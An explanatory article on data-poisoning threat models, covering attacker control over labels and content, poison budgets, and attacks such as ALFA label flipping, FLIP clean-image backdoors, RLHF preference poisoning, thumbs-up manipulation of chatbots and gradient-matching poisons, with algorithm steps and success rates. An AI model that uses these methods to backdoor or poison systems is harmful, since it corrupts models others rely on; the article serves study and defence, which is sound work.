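# What a Data Poisoner Can Change, and How Much: Capability Parameters in Poisoning Threat Models

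## What must a threat model say about the poisoner's power?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters some of the examples that developers collect, and training on them damages the model, so the attacker does not need to break into the finished system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first such attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2008. Chatbots now raise the same concern because developers train them on text from the open internet, where almost anyone can write.

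How much harm poisoning can do depends on the attacker's capabilities, which security researchers set out in a threat model. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". Two researchers studying poisoning can reach opposite conclusions simply because one assumed a more capable attacker.

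### How a model learns from samples

The simplest setting is supervised learning, where developers assemble a training set of samples. Each sample has content, such as an email or a photograph, and a label, the answer the model should give for it ("spam", "dog"). The model uses features, which are measurable attributes of the content. For an email, a feature might be whether a certain word occurs, how frequent the word is compared with ordinary language, or how many times a certain string of characters appears.

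Training then searches for the function f that minimizes the total loss, Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the content of sample i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ penalizes disagreement between the model's prediction and the label. Each sample adds one term to the sum, and malicious samples are counted in the same way as honest ones, so a poisoner can influence f through the samples they control.

Large language models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The next word serves as the label, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the content and the labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set, often questions paired with good answers, or answers with human ratings. The text and the judgement on it may come from different people, so an attacker may be able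 to tamper with one but not the other. A hundred documents are a negligible share of a pretraining corpus but may be a sizeable share of a fine-tuning set.

Poisoners have different goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's performance on ordinary inputs, perhaps until its owner switches it off. A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack makes the model behave in a certain way only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoor attacker therefore has to tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input when it is in use.

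### The three parameters and their notation

Whatever the goal, three facts fix the poisoner's power over the training set.

A threat model must say which parts of a sample the attacker controls. A label-only attacker can change only labels or ratings, a clean-label attacker can change a sample's content but not the label it receives, and some attackers control both.

A threat model must also specify how the corrupted samples get into the training set. Insertion means adding new samples and leaving the existing ones untouched. Modification means altering or replacing existing samples, so the size of the set stays the same.

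The last is how many. The poison budget is the limit that the threat model places on how much training data the attacker may corrupt. It can take the form of a poison count, m, the absolute number of poisoned samples, or of a poison share, ε, which is m divided by the size of the whole training set, N. Under modification that is simply

ε = m/N.

Under insertion the training set grows. If n is the number of clean samples, then N = n + m and

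ε = m/(n + m).

An attacker who inserts samples into a set of n clean ones needs m = εn/(1 − ε) of them to reach a share ε of the resulting set, while an attacker who modifies existing samples needs εn. The difference is negligible for small budgets. With 10,000 clean samples, a 1% share takes 101 insertions or 100 modifications. But for large budgets, the choice of denominator matters. An attacker who inserts n samples has a 50% share, which would be misreported as 100% if m were divided by the clean count alone.

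Below, ε always means the poison share, the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. In work on images, however, ε very often means the limit on how far the attacker may alter a single picture, for instance how much any pixel may change. That limit governs how visible each poisoned sample is, and it can be high when the poison share is low, or low when the share is high. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) sets separate limits for an attack on an image classifier, allowing at most 64 poisoned images and a change of less than 3.5% to any one of them. Older learning theory uses ε in a third way. In a bound by Kearns and Li that Barreno and colleagues cite, ε is the error rate the learner is allowed, and β is the poisoned fraction.

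### How researchers came to write the parameters down

Early taxonomies gave little detail about the poisoner's power. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes, of which only one, "influence", concerned capability. An attack was causative if it altered training through the data, and exploratory if it only probed or exploited an existing model. Poisoning is causative, and the axis gives no further detail about it. The other two axes, specificity and the type of security violation, describe the attacker's goals.

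The same paper did include a calculation in which quantity mattered, for a very simple anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything outside as suspicious. An attacker who wants a particular point accepted can repeatedly add data at the edge of the sphere to drag the centre towards that point. With n initial clean points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) attack points. Moving it half a radius therefore takes at least about 0.65n, or some 6,500 attack points against 10,000 clean ones. Because this minimum is proportional to the amount of clean data, a defender would learn very little from the number of attack points alone. But this detector relies on an average, and adding data stabilises averages unusually easily.

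By 2010 Barreno and colleagues were asking what fraction of the training data the attacker controls, "and to what extent". They also noted that the attacker may not be able to control the labels, for instance when people label the data carefully by hand. Where they were unsure, they preferred to overestimate the attacker, which is common practice in security. This is sensible for a defender, but a successful attack in such an experiment shows what an attacker with generous capabilities could do, and those capabilities need checking before anyone applies the result to a real system.

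*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) gives a fuller specification. It defines capability by four items: whether the attacker influences training or only testing; whether and how far the attack shifts the proportions of the classes; how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones; and which features the attacker can manipulate, and how far, given the constraints of the application. These items cover nearly everything in the three parameters, although they address labels only indirectly, through the classes.

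Their network-intrusion example illustrates these items. The detector learned from 20,000 packets of normal traffic. The attacker could add up to 20,000 more, with complete control over their features, which would make 50% of the training set poisoned. They thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control the majority. They then compared two settings of the same detector. The one that performed slightly better without an attack became the worse of the two once about 1% of the training set was poisoned, while the other barely changed until the share passed 30%. Predicting the damage from a given budget therefore also requires some description of the victim.

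Suciu and colleagues described more precisely what an attacker can put in the poisoned samples. Their FAIL model has four dimensions: Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. The first three cover what the attacker knows about the victim's system, and Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. The number of poisoned samples is a separate budget constraint.

One of their test cases shows why "controls the content" is too coarse. The target model predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using public vulnerability databases and Twitter posts. An attacker cannot add vulnerabilities to the databases, and so cannot insert new training examples. By posting tweets, the attacker can modify some features of vulnerabilities already in the training set, but not the features drawn from the databases or the label, which depends on whether an exploit exists. When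 the attacker could tamper with at most 20 vulnerabilities, the attack succeeded 6% of the time. Against a model that predicts data breaches, the success rate was 5% when the attacker had limited leverage and 63% in a scenario with more leverage.

Less leverage did not always lower the success rate. On the image classifier, attackers who could alter only three quarters of each picture succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 70% for those who could alter all of it. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to smaller, less conspicuous changes, but each figure is based on 100 targets, so the difference could be due to chance.

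NIST's current terminology keeps most of these distinctions. It lists "training data control", which means inserting or modifying samples, separately from "label limit", which covers whether the attacker also controls labels. Its definition of training data control gives the quantity only as "a subset".

### A spam filter and a budget of 100

Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and an attacker has a budget of 100 emails. The filter scores words roughly as SpamBayes does, the open-source filter attacked in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). Without a smoothing step, a word's score is s/(s + h), where s is the fraction of spam emails that contain the word and h is the fraction of legitimate emails that do. A score of 1 indicates spam and 0 indicates legitimate mail. The filter combines the scores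 of an email's most informative words to classify it.

**An attacker who can only press "not spam"** is a label-only attacker, and the attack is modification. The attacker changes the labels of 100 existing emails, so N stays at 10,000 and ε is exactly 1%. Suppose an obscure product name occurs in 100 spam emails and no legitimate ones, giving it a score of 1. Relabelling all 100 lowers the score to 0. If a word occurs in 2,000 spam emails, relabelling 100 of them lowers its score only to about 0.95. The attacker can make a small campaign look legitimate, but not spam in general, and can only use emails that have already arrived.

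*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar real case, in which spammers used bots to run large collections of hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes change only labels, but the spammers also sent mail from those accounts, so as a group they had more power than the "not spam" button alone gives.

**An attacker who can only write emails** is limited to insertion. Adding 100 emails makes N 10,100 and ε 100/10,100, or 0.99%. The attacker picks the words, and the filter's owner labels the emails "spam" because they are spam. This label hinders an attacker who wants spam delivered, but it is what an attacker needs to block legitimate mail. If a competitor's name occurs in 50 legitimate emails and no spam, 100 spam emails containing it raise its score from 0 to 0.66. The score of a common word, present in 1,000 legitimate emails,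 rises only to 0.09, but one email can contain many words and so raise all of their scores together.

Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with emails containing whole dictionaries. Their attacker wrote the bodies of the emails, had little control over the headers, and could never get a message trained as legitimate. Adding 101 of these messages to 10,000 made the filter useless to most people. Barreno and colleagues give figures for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. The filter had recognised 97% of legitimate mail, but this fell to 66% after an attack with an English dictionary and to 47% with a list of words common in online newsgroups.

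The 1% figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of the newsgroup emails, 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. Measured in words, the poison share was around 86%. A budget counted in samples means little if the attacker can make each sample as long as they like.

An attacker who can write 100 emails and label them "not spam" can train the filter to treat words it has never seen as signs of legitimate mail, then use those words in a future spam campaign. The attacker can also plant a backdoor by putting a rare feature in the 100 emails, so that the filter associates it with legitimate mail, and including that feature in later spam. The number of poisoned emails and their share of the training data are the same as for an attacker who can only write emails. Barreno and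 colleagues judged that control over labels would make it easier to get spam through the filter but would add little to an attack that blocks legitimate mail, so the value of a capability depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose, finally, that the owner collects ten times as much clean mail while the attacker still has 100 emails. This is called dilution, because the poison count stays fixed while the poison share falls, here to about 0.1%. Its effect on the competitor's name, whose score the writing attacker had pushed to 0.66, depends on the new mail. If the name appears in the new legitimate mail as often as in the old, its score drops to 0.17, which largely undoes the attack. If the new mail never mentions the name, its score is 0.67, so the 90,000 extra emails don't weaken the attack. The poison share is the same in both cases. Backdoor triggers normally resemble the second case because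 clean data hardly ever contain them, and in backdoor experiments the poison count does predict success better than the poison share.

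## What can an attacker do by changing only labels?

A label-only attacker's basic method is label flipping, which means changing the labels of some training samples from correct to incorrect. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that this has the advantage of adding no strange-looking artefacts to the data. Every email or photograph is genuine, and a few wrong labels look like ordinary labelling mistakes.

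### Why the choice of labels matters

An attacker can choose label errors that all push the model in the same direction. Accidental label errors are common, but models often perform well despite them. These errors are spread across the data and every class, so they push the model in conflicting directions, and correctly labelled neighbours usually outweigh them.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) tests label flipping on the support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes with a boundary and leaves the widest margin around it that the data allow. It uses a rule of thumb to choose which labels to flip. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treats that choice as an optimisation problem.

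Ideally, the attacker would find the m flips that produce the highest test error after the victim retrains. But each flip moves the boundary, which changes how much every other flip affects the error, so the attacker would have to compare whole combinations. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues started an exhaustive search and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

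Their shortcut, called ALFA, looks for wrong labels that fit the original model very badly and the retrained model very well. If the retrained model fits the wrong labels, it probably misfits the right ones. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. For each sample, compute the loss under its true label and under the flipped one. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the model's score for the sample.
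2. Give every possible flip a weight between 0 and 1, with the total no greater than the budget. Choose the weights that make the weighted sum of (new loss − original loss) as small as possible.
3. Retrain the SVM on the weighted data and recompute the new losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, usually within 5 to 10 rounds, then flip the labels with the largest weights.

A sample well inside its own class, with y·f(x) = 1.5, has a loss of 2.5 under the original model once its label is flipped. If the retrained boundary moves far enough to cut that loss to 0.2, the flip lowers the sum by 2.3. A sample almost on the boundary, with y·f(x) = 0.1, has a flipped loss of only 1.1, so it can lower the sum by at most 1.1. A careless labeller gets these borderline samples wrong, and they do the least damage. Samples farther from the boundary can lower the sum more, but only if a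 single new boundary fits many of their flipped labels at once, which is why the algorithm keeps retraining.

Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 labels in each of two artificial datasets of 100 training points. For SVMs that can draw curved boundaries, the test error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one dataset and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other, whereas flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed it.

They also ran the attack on ten real datasets and measured the share of labels an attacker must flip to push the error to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. These are five of the ten, with 200 training samples and curved boundaries:

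| Dataset | Random flips | Nearest the boundary first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 6.6% | 55.8% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| acoustic | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| seismic | 24.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| a9a | 31.5% | 74.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| satimage | 41.8% | 68.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

Across all ten datasets, random flipping took 1.9 to 3.5 times as many labels as ALFA. The optimisation mattered less when the SVM could draw only straight boundaries, and flipping the furthest samples first then beat ALFA on four of the ten.

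In 2011 Biggio and colleagues also proposed a correction to make SVMs more robust to wrong labels. It worked against random flips, but ALFA still did great damage to the corrected model. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) compared seven flipping strategies and again reached a test error of almost 50% on two datasets.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100, 200 and 300 training samples. Their results bear on whether to state the attacker's budget as a share or a count. With straight boundaries, the share an attacker needed stayed roughly constant. On the acoustic data it was 17.1%, 17.3% and 17.4%, so the count rose from about 17 flips to about 52. With curved boundaries, the share rose too, and on covtype it went from 1.4% to 3.9%, or from one or two flips to about twelve. A fixed number of flips therefore did less damage as the clean data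 grew, at least for an indiscriminate attack on a few hundred samples.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

A label-only attacker can't put a trigger into the training samples but can still plant a backdoor in two ways. For some years, researchers generally assumed that clean images were safe from backdoors.

One way to plant a backdoor by changing only labels is to use a feature that some of the images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong et al., 2024) gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If an attacker relabels all of them as one class, the model may learn to associate clouds with that class. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor with any cloudy photograph, or by adding clouds to a sunny one.

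The attacker needs a feature that appears in about as many photographs as they can relabel. If 10% of the photographs are cloudy and the attacker can relabel only 5%, the other cloudy photographs keep their correct labels and teach the model to ignore clouds. If the feature is too rare, the model has too few examples to learn a general rule. The feature should also be simple enough for the model to learn quickly and easy to add to a new image.

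In the experiments, the feature was a weighted sum of a few pixels in the bottom-right corner, with the cut-off set so that exactly 5% of the training images had it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the backdoor in one common type of image network worked on 89.9% of test images that naturally had the feature but on only 48.2% of images edited to have it. For a second type, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. When 2% of the training images had the feature, the backdoor failed on most of the edited images.

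A natural feature also makes the attack easier to dilute, because new, honestly labelled photographs will include cloudy ones, and each of these counts against the false rule.

The other way is to mislabel clean images chosen so that their wrong labels together have the same effect on training as a trigger. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, envisaged crowd workers as the attackers. Anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet, a well-known image dataset. The attack, FLIP, lets the attacker choose any trigger and has three steps.

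First the attacker trains an "expert" model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger, and saves its parameters at many points during training. The victim never receives this model or the triggered images.

The attacker then looks for labels that would steer a model along the same path without the trigger. Starting from a saved set of parameters θₖ, the attacker computes two training steps: one on the expert's poisoned batch, which leads to θₖ₊₁, and one on the clean versions of the same images with adjustable labels, which leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

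‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

the distance between the two results relative to the length of the expert's step. If this were zero at every step, training on clean images would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

The labels found this way are soft, meaning they spread probability over several classes, but a crowd worker can submit only one class per image. So in the last step the attacker ranks the images by how strongly the soft label favours a wrong class over the right one, and flips the labels of the top m.

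Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with three triggers. The attacker wanted the model to classify trucks as deer whenever the trigger was present.

| Labels flipped | Poison share | Faint wave pattern | Patches in four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
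| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 flips and the wave pattern, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. The choice of images matters even more here than for the SVM, because flipping random trucks to "deer" took about ten times as many labels. Success with 1,000 flips ranged from 21% to 99% depending on the trigger, so the number of flips alone is a poor measure of the danger.

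These results assume that the attacker knows the victim's training images and type of network. When the victim used a different but related network, 1,500 flips still gave 98% success, but when the victim adapted a large pretrained model, success fell to 40%. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for FLIP. Across six datasets, FLIP often lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 8 points before it reached even 50% success, and an owner would probably notice that drop. This test was harder because the trigger had to work on images from every class, not only trucks. Jha and colleagues had also found FLIP weaker in that setting.

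Xu and colleagues returned to natural features but used a generative network to search for the best one. The network learns to produce two versions of an image that differ clearly, for example in background colour, but look realistic and still belong to the same class. The attacker then relabels the training images that most resemble one of the versions. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a 97.9% success rate and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

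The reported poison share of 0.5% is a fraction of the images outside the target class. It amounts to 225 flipped labels, or 0.45% of the whole training set. The attacker changes few labels but has more work to do when using the backdoor, because the generative network has to redraw each test image, which requires the image's true class.

Attackers can do more when they control soft labels. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small student model on clean images, using the class probabilities predicted by a larger teacher model as labels. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor in the teacher had a success rate of only 0.2% in the student. A version of FLIP that directly adjusts the teacher's probabilities did backdoor the student, and it was stronger than the version limited to one class per image.

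### Checking the labels against the images

A label-only attacker leaves the images unchanged, so the defender can compare each label with its image. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested how much this comparison helps. They first reproduced the FLIP attack with 1,500 flipped labels. It succeeded 99.7% of the time for trucks and deer, and 94% to 99% of the time for three other pairs of classes.

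Inspecting the poisoned model itself worked badly, because training had already bent its internal features to fit the wrong labels. Dey and Islam instead took features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, deleted the images that looked most out of place in their assigned class, and retrained. For trucks and deer, deleting 2,981 of the 50,000 images cut the success rate to 0.2%. For the other three pairs, including dogs and cats, about 24% remained. (Even a clean model takes 6% of dogs carrying the trigger for cats.)

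The difference probably comes from how alike the classes are. By their measure, no truck in the dataset looks enough like a deer for the flip to pass unnoticed, whereas 265 dogs could pass as cats. An attacker who knew how the audit worked could choose flips of this kind, and the audit then found only 1.4% of them. But these flips made a poor backdoor. In a test where the defender deleted 5% of the data, the backdoor's success rate for dogs and cats was about 24%, and it would have been only four or five points higher with no deletions. This attacker didn't repeat the whole FLIP optimisation with the audit in mind, and one who did might do better.

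### When the label is a preference or a thumbs-up

The labels used to train a chatbot often record which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, R, which scores answers, and then tune the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If an attacker reverses a label, training raises the score of the answer the person rejected and lowers the score of the one they preferred.

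Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, attacked this stage by swapping the labels on 5% of the comparisons in a dataset of 330,000. The attacker wanted the chatbot to give longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by length, while remaining as safe as before so that nobody would notice.

RankPoison starts with the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scores almost equally, since swapping their labels does the least harm to safety training. Of these, it swaps the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length. The poisoned chatbot gave longer answers than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when the attacker picked at random among the pairs with a shorter preferred answer. RankPoison also increased harmful answers less, from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the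 random picks.

RankPoison's attacker can change only the ratings, not the prompts or either answer. Earlier attacks on preference data added a secret word to the prompts, which annotators normally can't do. But RankPoison's attacker can read the whole dataset and choose which 5% to corrupt, whereas a real annotator sees only the comparisons the developer assigns. Wang and colleagues describe this as a worst case.

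They also tried a backdoor whose trigger was a question word that many prompts already contained. The chatbot gave longer answers on 70.2% of prompts with the word and on 54.4% of those without it. This backdoor is weak compared with FLIP's, and it also affected prompts without the trigger. One likely reason is that the flipped ratings reach the chatbot only through the reward model.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary user who can reach a chatbot only through its normal interface. This attacker writes the prompt and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes the response. The spammers who voted "not spam" on mail they had sent themselves were in a similar position. Each rated conversation is a new sample, so the attack is insertion and the attacker isn't strictly label-only.

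The attacker has to get the model to write the falsehood before rewarding it. Hillel and colleagues do this with a prompt that asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker approves the false statement when it comes up and disapproves of the true one. The choice is random because training on a thumbs-up makes a response more likely, which has little effect if the model was already certain to give it. The prompt also includes the question the attacker hopes other people will ask, so the model connects the false answer with that question.

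The experiments simulated this feedback with 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) of them poisoned, and used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues report that a few hundred interactions were enough to teach a model claims about an imaginary animal, false financial news or insecure programming habits, which the model then repeated in other contexts.

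The highest figures come from an experiment in which the attacker wrote the responses directly into the training data. After training, one model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers, with almost no change in its general abilities. Hillel and colleagues present this as an upper limit, and it doesn't measure what an ordinary user can do. A 10% share is also a lot for one user of a popular chatbot, unless the developer collects very little feedback or the attacker runs many accounts.

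### Label flips and backdoors at the same poison share

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compares label flips with a backdoor whose attacker also controls content. It studies two models that make predictions about tables, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. A user gives such a model labelled rows together with the new rows to classify, and the model works from those examples without further training. The attacker therefore poisons the context given to the model and leaves its training clean.

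The task was to tell malicious network traffic from benign traffic, with 2,000 labelled rows as context. In the label-only attack, the attacker marked some malicious rows as benign. In the backdoor attack, the attacker also overwrote some measurements in those rows with a fixed, extreme value that served as the trigger.

On one of the two datasets, flipping 5% of the labels left accuracy at 99.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.1% for TabICL. Poisoning the same share with the backdoor made both models classify every triggered malicious row as benign. At 20%, label flips reduced accuracy to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL, while the backdoor still worked every time and left accuracy on ordinary rows above 99.8%. With only ten poisoned rows (0.5%), the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL.

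Control over content accounts for only part of this large gap. Nassiri and colleagues judged the label flips, an indiscriminate attack, by overall accuracy, whereas the backdoor had to change the output only on rows carrying its trigger. The label-only attacker also did not search for the most damaging rows, as ALFA and FLIP do. Nassiri and colleagues trained a third model, XGBoost, on clean data as a control, so the fact that neither attack affected it is not evidence that conventional models resist poisoning.

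## What does control over the content of samples add?

Comparing labels with images exposes an attacker who can change only labels, because that attacker puts wrong labels on unaltered images. A clean-label attacker leaves no such mismatch, because the labels are correct. For example, the attacker might post pictures online that a company then collects and labels correctly. The damage must therefore come from the content of the pictures.

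### Changing one prediction with correctly labelled images

An attacker who also controlled labels could easily change the model's answer for one chosen image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label, because large networks memorise such samples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to get the same result with correct labels. To make the model mistake a particular fish for a dog, the attacker slightly alters an ordinary photograph of a dog until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the fish. People still see a dog and label it "dog".

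Let f(x) be the values in the network's last layer before its output, t the target image (the fish) and b the base image (the dog). The poisoned image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the network's representation of the image towards that of the fish. The second keeps the image looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. This technique is called feature collision. When the victim trains on the poisoned image, the class boundary moves to put the image on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its representation is so close.

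Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, in which a developer freezes all but the last layer of an existing network and retrains that layer for a new task. The training set had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Adding one poisoned image (0.06% of the training set) changed the prediction for the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2% on average. But the setting favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 images, so it could fit every training image perfectly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the frozen network, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable only when the attacker has that knowledge.

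A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer. Retraining changed the early layers so that the network again represented the poisoned image like the rest of its class, while the target's representation stayed where it was. In this setting, the attacker needed about 50 poisoned images, roughly 0.1% of CIFAR-10, made from varied base images and each with a faint overlay of the target. The attack then made the network classify a chosen bird image as a dog about 60% of the time.

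Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed a method that copes much better with full retraining. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each sample contributes a gradient, which determines the direction of the step. A mislabelled copy of the target would push the parameters towards the wrong answer. The clean-label attacker can't add that copy, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimises

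1 − cos(g_target, g_poison),

where g_target is the gradient that the target would produce with the wrong label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients that the poisoned images produce with their correct labels. The value is 0 when the two point in exactly the same direction. FLIP, the label-only attack on CIFAR-10, works the other way round: it leaves the images alone and adjusts labels to imitate a poisoned training run.

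To carry out gradient matching, the attacker:

1. trains or downloads a clean model;
2. picks images from the class in which the target should end up;
3. adjusts their pixels, within a fixed limit, to bring the gradients into line;
4. repeats this from several random starting points and keeps the best set.

Victims normally crop and flip training images at random, which can spoil the alignment. When attackers applied the same crops and flips while preparing the poison, their success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 32.5% to 91.3%.

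In the main comparison, the attacker could poison 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Against a network trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, the success rate was 80% with 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8. A stricter CIFAR-10 benchmark also used a limit of 8, and the success rate was 45%, or 55% when the attacker prepared the poison on four models. The same poison succeeded only 7% to 8% of the time against a different type of network. Including that type in the preparation raised the rate to 35%, so knowledge of the victim still mattered a great deal.

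### Poisoning data that has no labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled samples, then trains on predictions above a confidence threshold as if they were real labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker who supplies only unlabelled images can exploit this.

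The attacker picks a labelled image x′ from the class they want and inserts a chain of blends between it and the target x*:

x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*, with α going from 0 to 1.

The model soon learns the correct label for x′. The next image in the chain is almost identical, so the model gives it the same label, trains on that, and then does the same with the image after it. Eventually the model gives the target this label too, so the attacker doesn't have to supply any wrong labels because the model produces them.

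Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned, and 91% of the time when 0.5% were. Success also depended on how the attacker spaced the blends. In one set of trials at 0.1%, the best spacing worked in seven of eight attempts. A spacing that left too few images near the target never worked, because the label spread most of the way along the chain and then stopped. The attack also relied on the attacker knowing at least one image in the labelled set. Without that knowledge, only about half the attacks succeeded, even when 1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned.

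More accurate training methods were easier to poison, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. Reviewing every unlabelled image by hand would help, but it would take up the time that unlabelled data is mainly used to save.

### Some targets are much easier than others

Carlini also ran the attack on 1,600 pairs of source and target images and found that some targets almost never changed class while others nearly always did, but he had no explanation for the difference. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, with 70% success on unusual aeroplanes compared with 53% on aeroplanes chosen at random.

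Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied these differences systematically, using gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They tried to get 100 pictures of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts per combination of picture and class and a poison share of 1%. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few combinations were close to it, since 58.7% succeeded every time and 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

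A defender can partly predict which images are vulnerable without running any attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 rounds each and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on planes that the models classified correctly almost throughout, and 93.8% of the time on the planes they got wrong most often. Some of the easy targets hardly need an attack, since the clean model already gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations across all ten classes. The method did not predict difficulty consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each.

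The differences grow as the budget shrinks. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs:

| Poison share | Poisoned images | Consistently classified dogs | Often misclassified dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

An experimenter who tested only at 1% would conclude that all dogs are about equally vulnerable, but at 0.25% the attack almost always succeeds for one group and succeeds only slightly more than half the time for the other.

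A larger budget does not always make up for a difficult target. In another test, on the ten easiest and ten hardest target images, attacks on the easy targets succeeded 70% of the time with 50 poisoned images. Attacks on the hard targets needed 750 to reach the same rate, and 2,500 raised it only to 72.5%. An attacker who must change one particular prediction may therefore need many times the budget of one who can choose among thousands of targets, so a threat model should specify whether the attacker can choose the target.

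### Backdoors with correct labels

The usual way to plant a backdoor in an image classifier requires control over both content and labels. The attacker stamps a small pattern on a few random images and labels them all as, say, birds. The pattern is the only thing these images have in common, so the model learns to associate it with the label "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that 75 such images, 0.15% of CIFAR-10, were enough to plant a backdoor.

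They then stamped the pattern only on images of birds, so every label was correct, and did the same for each of the other classes. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the backdoor worked more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern.

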